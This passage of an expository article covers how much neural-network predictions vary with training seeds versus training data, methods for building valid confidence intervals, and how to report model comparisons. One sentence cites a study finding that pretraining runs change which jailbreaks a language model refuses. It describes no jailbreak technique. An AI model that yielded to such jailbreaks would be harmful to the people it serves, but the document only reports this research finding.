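The data shares are very uncertain. Even without seed noise, a variance estimated from three normally distributed values has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 40 times the estimate. The apparent growth of the data share with difficulty could therefore be due to chance.

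A similar problem affects *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, which reports a standard deviation of 0.012 across data splits and 0.005 across 20 batch orders. The first figure comes from only three cross-validation splits, which differ in their test cases as well as their training data. With a different rule for ordering the batches, the standard deviation across splits was 0.031. The increase could reflect an interaction between data and batch order, but three splits are too few to establish one.

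### Pretrained language models

Few researchers can afford to train a language model from scratch many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same collection of English text, but the seed changed the initial weights and which texts went into each batch.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across seeds, except in two of the ten largest models, whose training became unstable. Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it was about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four equally popular options, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to about 63% of the questions.

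These runs show that procedural variability remains after training on hundreds of billions of words and word fragments, but they can't show whether it exceeds data variability, because they all used the same text. They also mix the two sources slightly. The software shuffled the documents before cutting them into training sequences, so each seed produced different sequences.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) varied both the training text and the seed. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 data recipes, each a corpus with its own sources and filtering rules, using three seeds. At the largest size, one billion parameters, the standard deviation across seeds was as high as two percentage points of accuracy for some recipes on most tasks.

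They also compared seed noise with the spread between the recipes' average scores, using models with 150 million parameters. Their relative size depended on the test. Some tests had little seed noise, while others had a wide spread between recipes, and either property made it easier to predict from small models which recipe would be better for large ones. Across the ten tests combined, the ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking for large models in about 80% of recipe pairs.

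A confidence interval for data variability would cover the differences between models trained on different random samples from the same population of documents. The spread between recipes doesn't measure this, because each recipe is a deliberate choice of different text. Two random samples of the same filtered web pages would probably give much more similar models than web pages and an educational corpus would. Even if changing the recipe has a larger effect than changing the seed, that doesn't show that sampling variation is also larger than the seed effect.

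### Why the results conflict

The table gives rough estimates of training's share of the combined variance from data and training, counting the interaction between the two as part of training's share. It includes two experiments described earlier.

| Experiment | Training examples | How the data changed | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Blume, simulated patients | 500 | Fresh samples | 7% |
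| Prastalo and Jablonka, chemistry | 304 to 4,658 | Bootstrap | 6–16% on seven datasets, 29% and 56% on two |
| Sahu and Pandey, agents | Small batches | Independent batches | 48–79% |
| Jain and Bates, images and text | 900 to 1.28 million | Dirichlet reweighting | 69–90% |
| Jiménez and colleagues, taxi trips | 12,067 | Separate parts of one dataset | 87% |

#### Dataset size

If data variability shrinks faster than procedural variability as the dataset grows, training's share of the total variation should rise. Huang and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. The table shows a similar tendency, since the lowest shares come from small datasets.

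Dataset size can't fully explain which source is larger. Training randomness was the larger source with only 900 skin-lesion images, and in Jiménez and colleagues' simulation it exceeded data variability at almost every test point with 500 or fewer examples. A small dataset can also increase the variation from training randomness. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), validation scores varied more between seeds on smaller datasets, and on two of them many runs did little better than always guessing the most common class.

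Prastalo and Jablonka varied the size of the BACE dataset from 200 to 968 molecules. Churn fell from 18.2% with 200 molecules to 14.9% with 800, then rose to 16.1% with all 968. The divergence between predicted probabilities shrank roughly as the inverse fifth root of the dataset size, much more slowly than classical theory predicts for a variance, which should shrink in inverse proportion to the dataset size. Because the experiment measured only the combined variation from training randomness and data sampling, it can't show which of the two shrank so slowly.

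#### Width

Neal and colleagues tested width directly, but only in networks with one hidden layer. Their result fits the low procedural shares in chemistry, where most of the networks had about 590,000 weights for at most 4,658 examples. It doesn't explain why training randomness was the larger source on CIFAR-10, where the network had about 11 million weights for 50,000 images. That is more than 200 weights per image, compared with about 127 per molecule on the largest chemistry dataset. The CIFAR-10 network was also much deeper, but nobody has tested whether depth accounts for the difference.

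#### Pretraining

Pretraining should reduce procedural variability, because every run starts from the same learned weights and only the new layers begin at random. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were usually more stable under training randomness. In Jain and Bates's ratios, as expected, data mattered relatively more in the two tasks that used pretrained models than in the two that trained models from scratch. But the tasks also differed in size, subject and model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

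Pretraining also can't explain the conflict with the chemistry results. The main chemistry models started from random weights, which should have made their procedural share larger than that of the skin-lesion and news classifiers, but it was smaller on most of the datasets.

#### The way the data were redrawn

The Dirichlet weights that Jain and Bates used may understate data variability more than the bootstrap does. Neither they nor Prastalo and Jablonka compared the two methods on the same networks, so this explanation remains untested.

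The BACE and skin-lesion datasets are about the same size, but the data variance is about 5.7 times the training variance for BACE and 0.45 times for skin lesions. Reweighting would have to understate the data variance about 13-fold to explain the whole difference.

Sahu and Pandey tested another change in how the data were redrawn. On their hardest task, independent batches gave four times the variance of subsamples from a single batch. An error that large could change which source appears larger in many experiments. But Jiménez and colleagues drew fresh datasets in their simulation and still found that training randomness dominated, so the method of redrawing can't explain every such result.

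#### The quantity measured

The answer can depend on the measure, even for the same models. For mutagenicity, averaging five seeds reduced the divergence between predicted probabilities by 23% but churn by only 4%. Churn counts only changes of predicted class, so it includes a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 but not one from 0.70 to 0.95. Mutual information gives extra weight to variation near 0 and 1, where a change of class is least likely.

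An average over all test cases can also hide differences between classes. In the dataset on passage into the brain, 78% of the test molecules belong to one class. Churn was 5.2% for those molecules and 18.0% for the rest.

Which source is larger also depends on whether one measures an overall rate or individual answers. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied both the pretraining seed and the data recipe. They found that the recipe had more effect on how often a model refused requests, but the pretraining run had more effect on which ones it refused.

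## Can valid confidence intervals still be built?

Valid intervals are possible, but every known method requires many training runs, produces wide intervals, restricts the kind of network or changes the quantity being estimated. An analyst can average out procedural variability over many seeds, subtract it using a second network, avoid it by fitting a model that has only one solution, or widen the interval to include it. The table assumes 50 resampled datasets for a full bootstrap and five networks per ensemble.

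| Treatment of procedural variability | Method | Target of the interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average it out | Bootstrap of ensembles | Limit of the seed average | 255 |
| Subtract it | PNC predictor with batching or the cheap bootstrap | Limit of the seed average | At least 4 |
| Avoid it | Bootstrap of a convex network | Best fit of that model to the population | 51, most of them short |
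| Avoid it | Network with fixed random hidden weights | The true function, if the network can approximate it closely | 1, for the last layer only |
| Include it | Bootstrap of single networks with fresh seeds | Limit of the seed average | 51 |
| Include it | Conformal prediction | A future outcome | 1 |

### Averaging over seeds

To bootstrap an ensemble, the analyst trains five networks on the original data and five more on each of the 50 resampled datasets. The interval is centred on the original ensemble's prediction, and its width comes from the spread of the 50 refitted ensembles' predictions.

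Huang and colleagues consider it barely feasible to train an ensemble of neural networks on every resampled dataset. As the dataset grows, each ensemble may need more members to keep its seed noise small compared with the data error.

An interval can be valid even when seed noise is not negligible. Each ensemble refitted to resampled data also has five members, so the spread between these ensembles contains as much leftover seed noise as the original ensemble's prediction. If the errors are roughly normal and every run has a fresh seed, the interval has the right width even for small ensembles or single networks. When data and procedural variance are equal, the interval is about 10% wider for an ensemble of five than one that allows for the data alone, and 41% wider for a single network. The single network needs 51 training runs, compared with 255 for the ensemble. Both intervals still depend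 on how well resampling imitates new data.

### Subtracting the seed effect

The PNC predictor uses one extra network to remove the effect of the starting weights, which in theory leaves only data variability. Huang and colleagues prove that its error is then approximately normal in large samples, with a variance of $\sigma^2(x)/n$. They also give a formula for estimating $\sigma^2(x)$ from the two trained networks, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. With 100,000 examples, that matrix has ten billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes. (Anyone who uses the formula should divide the estimated standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, as the proof does. The theorem itself is printed with $n$.)

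They therefore recommend two methods that never estimate $\sigma^2(x)$ separately. One is PNC-enhanced batching, which adapts a technique from the analysis of computer simulations:

1. Split the training data at random into $m'$ equal batches, with $m'$ at least 2.
2. Train a base network and an auxiliary network on each batch, and subtract to get one PNC prediction per batch.
3. Calculate the mean $\psi_B$ and the standard deviation $S_B$ of these predictions.
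4. Report the interval $\psi_B\pm q\,S_B/\sqrt{m'}$, where $q$ comes from the t distribution with $m'-1$ degrees of freedom.

Suppose four batches give predictions of 136, 142, 139 and 135 points for the average blood pressure of people of a certain age. Their mean is 138 and their standard deviation is 3.16. With three degrees of freedom, $q$ is 3.18, so the 95% interval is 138 plus or minus 5.0 points.

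The method works because the unknown variance cancels. Each batch prediction is approximately $h^*(x)+cZ_j$, where $c$ is the unknown standard error and the $Z_j$ are independent standard normal variables. The error of the mean is then $c\bar Z$, and the standard deviation of the batch predictions is $c$ times the standard deviation of the $Z_j$, written $S_Z$. In the ratio

$$\frac{\psi_B-h^*(x)}{S_B/\sqrt{m'}}=\frac{c\,\bar Z}{c\,S_Z/\sqrt{m'}}=\frac{\bar Z}{S_Z/\sqrt{m'}},$$

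$c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If the data were twice as variable, the error and the estimated standard error would both double, and their ratio would have the same distribution. This is the t distribution, which statisticians tabulated long ago.

The other method is the PNC-enhanced cheap bootstrap, which keeps the dataset whole:

1. Calculate the PNC prediction $\psi_C$ from the full dataset.
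2. Draw $n$ records with replacement, train a new base network and a new auxiliary network on them, and calculate the PNC prediction again. Do this $R$ times, where $R$ can be as low as 1.
3. Calculate $S_C$, the square root of the average squared difference between the $R$ new predictions and $\psi_C$.
4. Report the interval $\psi_C\pm q\,S_C$, where $q$ comes from the t distribution with $R$ degrees of freedom.

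In large samples, the difference between a refit and the original prediction is independent of the original prediction's error and has the same normal distribution, so their common variance cancels as before. The formula doesn't divide $S_C$ by $\sqrt R$, because more refits improve the estimate of the standard error without making the original prediction more accurate.

Huang and colleagues recommend batching for large datasets and the cheap bootstrap for small ones. If a hospital has 500 patients, splitting them into four batches leaves only 125 in each. Networks trained on so few patients may share a bias, which averaging across batches would not remove.

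Batching also offers some protection when the PNC predictor doesn't remove all the training randomness, for instance because the networks are too narrow or batch order matters. If every batch has its own seed, the leftover noise makes the batch predictions differ more, which widens the interval. Batching could even work with ordinary networks and no auxiliary ones, though the intervals would be wider. In the cheap bootstrap, leftover noise in $\psi_C$ affects all the differences, which tends to make the interval too wide. If this noise had the same variance as the data error, a nominal 95% interval with many refits would cover about 99% of the time.

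### The price of using few networks

Both methods need at least four networks, either two batches of two or the original pair and one refitted pair. With only four, the analyst has one degree of freedom for estimating the standard error, and the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 12.7. If the original blood pressure prediction were 138 points and a single refit gave 141, the interval would run from 100 to 176.

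The last column of the table compares the average interval width with the width when the variance is known. The figures apply to both methods.

| Networks | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.71 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.30 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.18 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.78 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 9 | 2.26 | 1.1 |

Going from four networks to six cuts the average interval width by more than 60%, so training only the minimum of four is rarely sensible. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues trained eight networks for batching and ten for the cheap bootstrap.

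### How often the intervals cover the target

Huang and colleagues tested the intervals on the simulated data described earlier, in which the outcome is a sum of sines. For each of 16 combinations of dataset size and number of input variables, they generated 100 datasets and counted how many of the intervals contained the true value at one fixed input. For comparison, they built intervals from Monte Carlo dropout, setting the dropout rate to make them about as wide as the tested intervals or wider.

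| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNC-enhanced batching | 95–99% | 97.3% | 92–96% | 94.1% |
| PNC-enhanced cheap bootstrap | 97–100% | 98.7% | 94–99% | 96.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86–99% | 93.3% | 80–97% | 88.3% |

With 100 repetitions, each coverage figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so an observed 95% is compatible with a true coverage of 89 to 98%. Averaged over all 16 settings, where the standard error is only about half a point for the 95% intervals, both PNC methods produce intervals that contain the true value too often. Huang and colleagues count any coverage at or above the nominal level as a success, but in theory, coverage should equal the nominal level in large samples, so the intervals in these tests were wider than necessary.

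The bootstrap probably contributed to the excess width. In theory, the batching intervals should have been about 12% wider than the cheap bootstrap's because they had one fewer degree of freedom, but the cheap bootstrap's intervals were 25 to 56% wider than the batching intervals. This would be expected if networks gain little from duplicate records.

The intervals are also wide for such an easy problem. The outcomes contain very little noise, and the sine function is almost straight over the input range of 0 to 0.2. With two inputs and 1,024 examples, an ordinary linear regression would be off by about 0.0003 at the test point, whereas the average batching interval was plus or minus 0.0076. The test point was at the exact centre of the inputs, but seed effects tend to be largest far from the training data. These experiments therefore show little about coverage near the edge of the data or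 with noisy outcomes.

Some results in the appendix are weaker. On a second simulated dataset, coverage fell as low as 94% for 95% intervals and 87% for 90% intervals, which could be due to chance. The cheap bootstrap's intervals were roughly three to five times as wide as those from batching. With two inputs, their average midpoint was between 0.0184 and 0.0186 for the three smaller dataset sizes, but the true value was 0.0200. Chance alone should not produce an error this large in an average over 100 datasets, so the predictions were probably biased.

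Huang and colleagues also used three real datasets, on house prices, concrete strength and the energy use of buildings. Because they could not redraw such data, they added fresh artificial noise to the recorded outcomes 40 times and treated the recorded outcome of a held-out case as the truth. The 95% intervals from batching covered the recorded outcome in all 40 repetitions for 13 of the 15 test cases. Coverage of the cheap bootstrap's 95% intervals fell to 92.5% for two cases, and its 90% intervals covered one case only 85% of the time. The nominal 95% dropout intervals did much worse, with coverage of 67.5% to 90%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imprecise because a recorded outcome itself contains noise.

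### Making the training problem convex

A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so a run that reaches it gives the same predictions whatever the seed. Du, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks*, applied the bootstrap to a convex version of a small image classifier. An ordinary convolutional network passes the same filters over every patch of an image and then weights the results. The convex version instead gives each patch $z_p(x)$ its own list of coefficients $A_p$ and adds up the scores:

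$$f(x)=\sum_p A_p^{\top}z_p(x).$$

A penalty on the matrix of all the coefficients favours solutions in which the patches share a few patterns, much as they would share filters.

Convexity also makes the bootstrap faster. Each refit can start from the previous solution, which cuts the training steps by about a factor of ten. This would be invalid for an ordinary network, because training would settle in the minimum nearest to the previous solution, and the refit would then depend on records outside its own resampled dataset.

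Du and colleagues prove that the bootstrap reproduces the sampling distribution of this model's predictions around the model's best fit to the population, which may differ from the truth. To connect that best fit to the truth, they assume that a two-layer network with linear activation functions can classify every image correctly. This assumption excludes any problem whose labels contain real noise.

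Their experiments do not test coverage. They report interval length and the fit of the predicted probabilities, and they treat shorter intervals as better. On a dataset of clothing images, the average length was 0.072 for the convex network and 0.105 for a bootstrap of ordinary networks. The shorter intervals could mean that removing the seed effect made the predictions more stable, but intervals that are too short would score just as well on this measure. In one demonstration, they also limited each refit to five training iterations. If that was too few to reach the minimum, the refits still depended on their starting points.

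The convex model has only two layers, so for harder images Du and colleagues feed it features computed by a large pretrained network. The convex part still has one solution for a given set of features, but a network pretrained with another seed would supply different features and therefore change the target. The theory also requires that the network was pretrained without the training data. If no such network is available, they suggest training one on the data and then making it "forget", for example by continuing to train it on unrelated images until its accuracy falls to chance. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee.

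### Assuming an exact minimum

Other recent methods keep ordinary networks but assume that every training run finds the exact minimum of the loss. The intervals of Madrid Padilla and colleagues for dense networks are of this kind. They centre the interval on the average of $\tilde B$ refits to artificial outcomes, and its half-width is

$$\Delta=2\sqrt{\frac{a}{\alpha\tilde B}}+b,$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval, $b$ is a small correction and $a$ combines the errors on held-out data with terms that allow for their randomness.

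With outcomes between −1 and 1, 10,000 examples and $\tilde B=100$, these extra terms alone make $\Delta$ about 0.47, so the interval covers almost half the possible range even if the networks fit nearly perfectly. The procedure also needs more than 200 training runs in this case, because it uses another, larger set of refits to measure the errors. Madrid Padilla and colleagues offer a more practical formula that estimates the corrections from the data, but describe the result as an approximation to the guaranteed interval.

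Averaging the refits doesn't remove all the seed noise either, because a single network, trained at the start, generates the artificial outcomes for every refit. If that network's seed makes its prediction 0.05 too high for some patient, the refits will tend to reproduce the error, however many the analyst averages.

*Deep Bootstrap* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a conditional diffusion model, a network that turns random noise step by step into plausible outcomes for a given input. To predict the average blood pressure at age 80, for example, the analyst generates many readings for that age and averages them. For the bootstrap, the model generates a new outcome for every person in the dataset, and the analyst trains a new diffusion model on these artificial data. The analyst repeats this many times and calculates the interval from the distribution of differences between the new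 predictions and the original one.

Their theory treats the fitted model as the exact minimum of its training loss, so it doesn't describe the effect of starting weights. In practice, refitting with new seeds would add procedural variability, and the interval would partly account for it.

The convergence theorem in *Deep Bootstrap* also doesn't by itself guarantee valid intervals. It shows that the bootstrap distribution of the prediction and its true sampling distribution become close as the dataset grows. But both distributions may be shrinking towards the same point, which would bring them close even if one stayed twice as wide as the other. If the bootstrap's standard deviation were 0.01 and the true one 0.02, a nominal 95% interval would cover only about 67% of the time. The coverage result therefore needs the separate assumption that the two distributions still match after rescaling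 to the size of the actual error.

### Freezing the random part

In *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026) study networks whose hidden weights stay fixed at their random starting values. They fit only the last layer, using linear regression with a small penalty on large coefficients. The fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and a single fit is enough to build a confidence interval.

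Random neurons become redundant as their number grows. Some combinations of them barely vary across the data, so the regression can hardly determine the corresponding coefficients. Ballarin and colleagues prove that this redundancy is unavoidable for a broad class of networks, but that an interval can still be valid if the quantity of interest doesn't depend too heavily on the poorly determined combinations. This holds even when some combinations don't vary at all.

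The theory treats the hidden weights as given, so a different draw leads to a different regression. These regressions estimate the same target only if each network's error in approximating the true function is small compared with the standard error. The main simulations by Ballarin and colleagues test this, because they use new hidden weights as well as new data in each of 1,000 repetitions. The target was a summary of the whole function, the integral of its square. Nominal 95% intervals covered it 88 to 93% of the time with 100 examples and 15 neurons, and 94 to 95% of the time with 3,000 examples and 40 neurons.

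Intervals for the function's value at a single point were less reliable. Ballarin and colleagues built them with a bootstrap for which they have no theory, and tested it at the top of a narrow peak. A stronger penalty flattens the peak and lowers the prediction there, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for this bias. With a penalty of 0.01, coverage was very poor, both at the peak and for an average over the whole function. Even at 0.0001, the prediction at the peak was much more sensitive to the penalty than the average. A badly chosen penalty can therefore void the coverage guarantee even though training has no randomness left.

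Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, train the networks first and freeze them afterwards. Their application comes from particle physics, where a density ratio $r(x)$ describes how many times more likely a measurement $x$ is under one process than under another. They model it as

$$\log r(x)=\sum_i w_i f_i(x),$$

where each $f_i$ is a trained network and $w_i$ is its weight in the ensemble. An ordinary deep ensemble gives every member the same weight, but here the analyst estimates the weights, preferably from data that the networks have not seen. With ten networks there are only ten weights to estimate, so classical large-sample theory applies to them.

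Benevedes and Thaler's intervals assume that some set of weights reproduces the true ratio exactly. They class random initialisation and imperfect training as possible sources of "mismodelling", a mismatch between the model and reality that the intervals do not cover. If the assumption holds, omitting these sources does no harm, because networks trained with other seeds would lead to the same ratio. If it fails, each set of networks approaches its own limit as the data grow, and the interval narrows around the wrong value. In their tests, which included estimating the share of quark jets in a simulated mixture of particle jets, the intervals had the intended coverage.

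Physicists also use the Neyman construction, an older method that stays valid however badly a network is trained. They treat the network's output as an arbitrary statistic and simulate its distribution for each possible value of the physical quantity they want to measure. The interval contains the values for which the observed output would not be unusual. A poor network only makes the interval wider. The method needs a trustworthy simulator and a very large number of simulations, and it gives an interval for the physical quantity, not for the network's prediction.

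### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is similarly independent of how well training went, and it needs no simulator. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Set aside some records for calibration, and train a network on the rest with any seed.
2. Calculate the network's absolute error on each of the $k$ calibration records.
3. For a 95% interval, take the error that ranks $0.95(k+1)$ from the smallest, rounding up. Call it $q$.
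4. For each new case, report the network's prediction plus or minus $q$.

With 99 calibration records, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration records, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has a 95% probability of being no larger than $q$.

This argument does not depend on how the network was trained. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function that produces both the calibration errors and the new error. A bad seed makes the errors larger and the interval wider, but does not change the chance that the new error ranks among the smallest 95. The guarantee therefore holds for networks of any width, with any number of local minima, and for training that stopped early. It also holds for a finite number of records, unlike the large-sample guarantees of the PNC methods.

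The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration records to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, but patients from another hospital or a later year may not. The analyst also can't use the calibration records for anything that shapes the network, including deciding when to stop training. Someone who tries 20 seeds and keeps the one with the smallest calibration errors loses the guarantee. So does someone who calibrates one network and then retrains it on all the records with a new seed, because $q$ describes the old network's errors.

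The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. For any one set of 99 calibration records, coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. Huang and colleagues note that a guarantee for one particular prediction rule is much harder to obtain than this average one. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients, for instance 99% for the young and 80% for the old.

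Conformal intervals cover future outcomes because they are calibrated on the differences between predictions and observed outcomes. Nobody observes the underlying function, so an interval for it can't be calibrated this way. In the blood pressure example, where individual readings scatter around the average by 10 points, a conformal interval will extend about 20 points either side of the prediction. Collecting more data hardly narrows it, although the width of a confidence interval for the average would shrink towards zero.

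A 95% conformal interval misses the underlying function's value, the true average, at most 10% of the time if an outcome is equally likely to fall above or below that average. This is because when an interval misses the true average, the outcome has at least an even chance of falling outside it too, and outcomes fall outside their intervals at most 5% of the time. But this guarantee is also an average over patients, and the interval is far too wide to show which of two retrained networks is closer to the truth. If one predicts 130 points for a patient and the other 138, both can have valid conformal intervals of plus or minus 20 points.

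With yes-or-no outcomes, conformal prediction is even less informative about the function. For the patient whose true risk of death is 0.38, a valid 95% prediction set will usually contain both death and survival, just as it would if the risk were 0.50.

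## What should be reported when models or training methods are compared?

Researchers usually compare models by average scores, such as accuracy, rather than by individual predictions. A measured score depends on the training data, the training randomness and a third source of variation, the finite set of test examples. A network that would classify 94% of all possible photographs correctly could score 93.7% on one test set and 94.3% on another.

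### Claims about a model and claims about a method

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a trained model, which it calls an artifact, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and how the initial weights are drawn. A hospital choosing between two trained networks needs to compare artifacts, but a researcher who proposes a new training method is making a claim about procedures and has to show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

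| Claim | What the interval must allow for |
|---|---|
| This network is more accurate than that one | Test examples |
| This method gives better networks on this training set | Test examples and seeds |
| This method gives better networks on data of this kind | Test examples, seeds and training sets |

A finished network has fixed weights. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that when a company buys access to a model, for example, the test data are the only source of variation left. If the model scores 94.4% on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 0.45 points.

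Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If, on a test set of 10,000 images, network A alone is right on 170 and network B alone on 130, A's accuracy is 0.40 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.74. This is fairly good evidence that A is the better network, but much weaker evidence that its training method is better, because retraining B with another seed might have closed the gap. How likely that is depends on how much the networks' true accuracy varies between seeds.

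### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

In 2023, Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. He split the 10,000 test images in half. The best quarter of runs on the first half beat the average there by an estimated 0.26 points, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. On the second half, the same runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

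Most of the luck was therefore specific to the test images. To estimate how much the true accuracy varied, Jordan subtracted the variance that would arise if each network made its errors independently from image to image:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{true accuracy})\approx\mathrm{Var}(\text{measured accuracy})-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. The measured standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have given 0.145. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of the true accuracy was 0.033 points, so its variance was about 20 times smaller than that of the measured accuracy.

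#### Stable accuracy, changing predictions

If errors are independent, accuracy can stay almost constant while many predictions change. Suppose a two-class test set has 9,000 easy images, which every network gets right, and 1,000 hard ones, which each network gets right half the time. Two networks will disagree on about 500 images, or 5% of the test set. The number of images that only the first network gets right will be close to the number that only the second gets right, so accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points across networks.

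Real errors were close to independent. In one pair of CIFAR-10 images, 36.2% of the networks were right about the first and 60.7% about the second. If the errors had been independent, 21.97% of the networks would have been right about both. In fact, 21.83% were right about both.

For two-class tasks, Jordan also derived a way to predict the spread without retraining. It assumes that the networks are calibrated as a group, so that if 30% of them call an image a cat, it has a 30% chance of being one. When true accuracy barely varies, the standard deviation of measured accuracy is then approximately

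$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}}.$$

This estimate closely matched the measured spread on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. For a 5% error rate and 10,000 images, it gives 0.16 percentage points, as in the example.

#### What more seeds can't remove

Running more seeds on the same test images improves an accuracy estimate only up to a point. For Jordan's 64-epoch networks, one run estimates the method's true average accuracy with a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points. Ten runs reduce this to 0.18, and 60,000 runs hardly reduce it further, because they all share the same 10,000 images. Reducing it much more would require more test images.

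#### Exceptions

The seed can matter more when training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. He estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, which is about 100 times the variance. Retraining the larger model several times and keeping the run with the best validation score can therefore give a better model, whereas for the smaller one it mostly selects a run that suits the validation set. Stopping training too soon has a similar effect. After four epochs on CIFAR-10, true accuracy varied by 0.52 points.

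Distribution shift was the other exception. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and found that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on photographs of the same kind, but 0.257 points on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Seeds that give nearly the same accuracy on familiar data can give noticeably different accuracy on unfamiliar data. Jordan had no explanation for this.

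### Resampling seeds and test examples together

The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues produces an interval for a method's average score that allows for both the seeds and the test examples. It starts from a grid of results. In this small example, 1 marks a correct answer:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seed 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
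| Seed 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average score is 8/12, or 67%. The analyst then does the following:

1. Draw three seeds with replacement, for instance 1, 1 and 3.
2. Draw four questions with replacement, for instance 2, 2, 3 and 4.
3. Average the results for these seeds on these questions. Here each of the three rows contributes three correct answers, so the new average is 9/12, or 75%.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 1,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty of the original 67%.

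To compare two methods, the analyst calculates both averages in every repetition and records the difference. Each repetition uses the same questions for both methods. If the networks come in pairs, such as a pretrained model and a modified version of it, each repetition also uses the same seeds for both. Otherwise, the analyst draws seeds separately for each method.

Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a system's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job. Among 25 copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with only one copy could have found a value anywhere in that range. They then trained each copy further on text with randomly swapped pronouns. The average correlation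 fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the paired analysis gave a p-value of 0.001.

They also pretrained 25 new copies entirely on the swapped text, which gave an average of 0.19. Whether this was better than the further training depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value for the improvement |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

An analyst who resampled only the seeds would have reported strong evidence for the more expensive method, but that evidence would have applied only to these 60 occupations.

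The method's guarantee applies when there are many seeds and many test examples. With three seeds, resampling understates the variance between seeds by a third on average. Pretraining enough copies takes a lot of computation, since each BERT run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Sellam and colleagues released their 25 copies so that other researchers would not have to repeat the pretraining.

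### Why vary the data as well?

All 25 models were trained on the same text, so the Multi-Bootstrap supports claims about a method when it is trained on that text. To make claims about other data of the same kind, researchers also need to train models on new training sets.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much test scores varied on five tasks when they changed one source of variation at a time. Resampling the data had the largest effect, and changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. But each resampling changed the test examples as well as the training examples, because the models were tested on the records left out of training. A simple model of test-set noise roughly reproduced the spread on the three classification tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that the choice of training data matters more than the seed. It is still a good reason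 to use several data splits, which vary both sets of examples together.

Their argument for varying more sources rests on correlation. If 100 runs share a data split, they also share whatever advantage that split happens to give, and averaging can't remove it. For $k$ runs that each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

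With $\rho=0.5$, even an unlimited number of runs is only as informative as two independent ones. With $\rho=0.1$, the limit is ten.

In the experiments, 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights were at best as informative as two independent runs. Changing only the data split raised the equivalent number of independent runs to between two and ten, depending on the task. Changing every source of variation except the search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, raised it to between two and 100. These 100 runs took 21 hours, the same as when only the initial weights changed. Repeating the search for every run would have taken 1,070 hours.

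#### How large a difference is enough?

Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing two methods, A and B, by the probability that A beats B in a single run. An analyst estimates this probability by training both methods on the same series of data splits and counting how often A wins. Under their criterion, A is better if the confidence interval for the probability lies above 0.5 and extends beyond 0.75. If the two methods' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a probability of 0.75 means that A's average score is higher by about one standard deviation of a single run's score.

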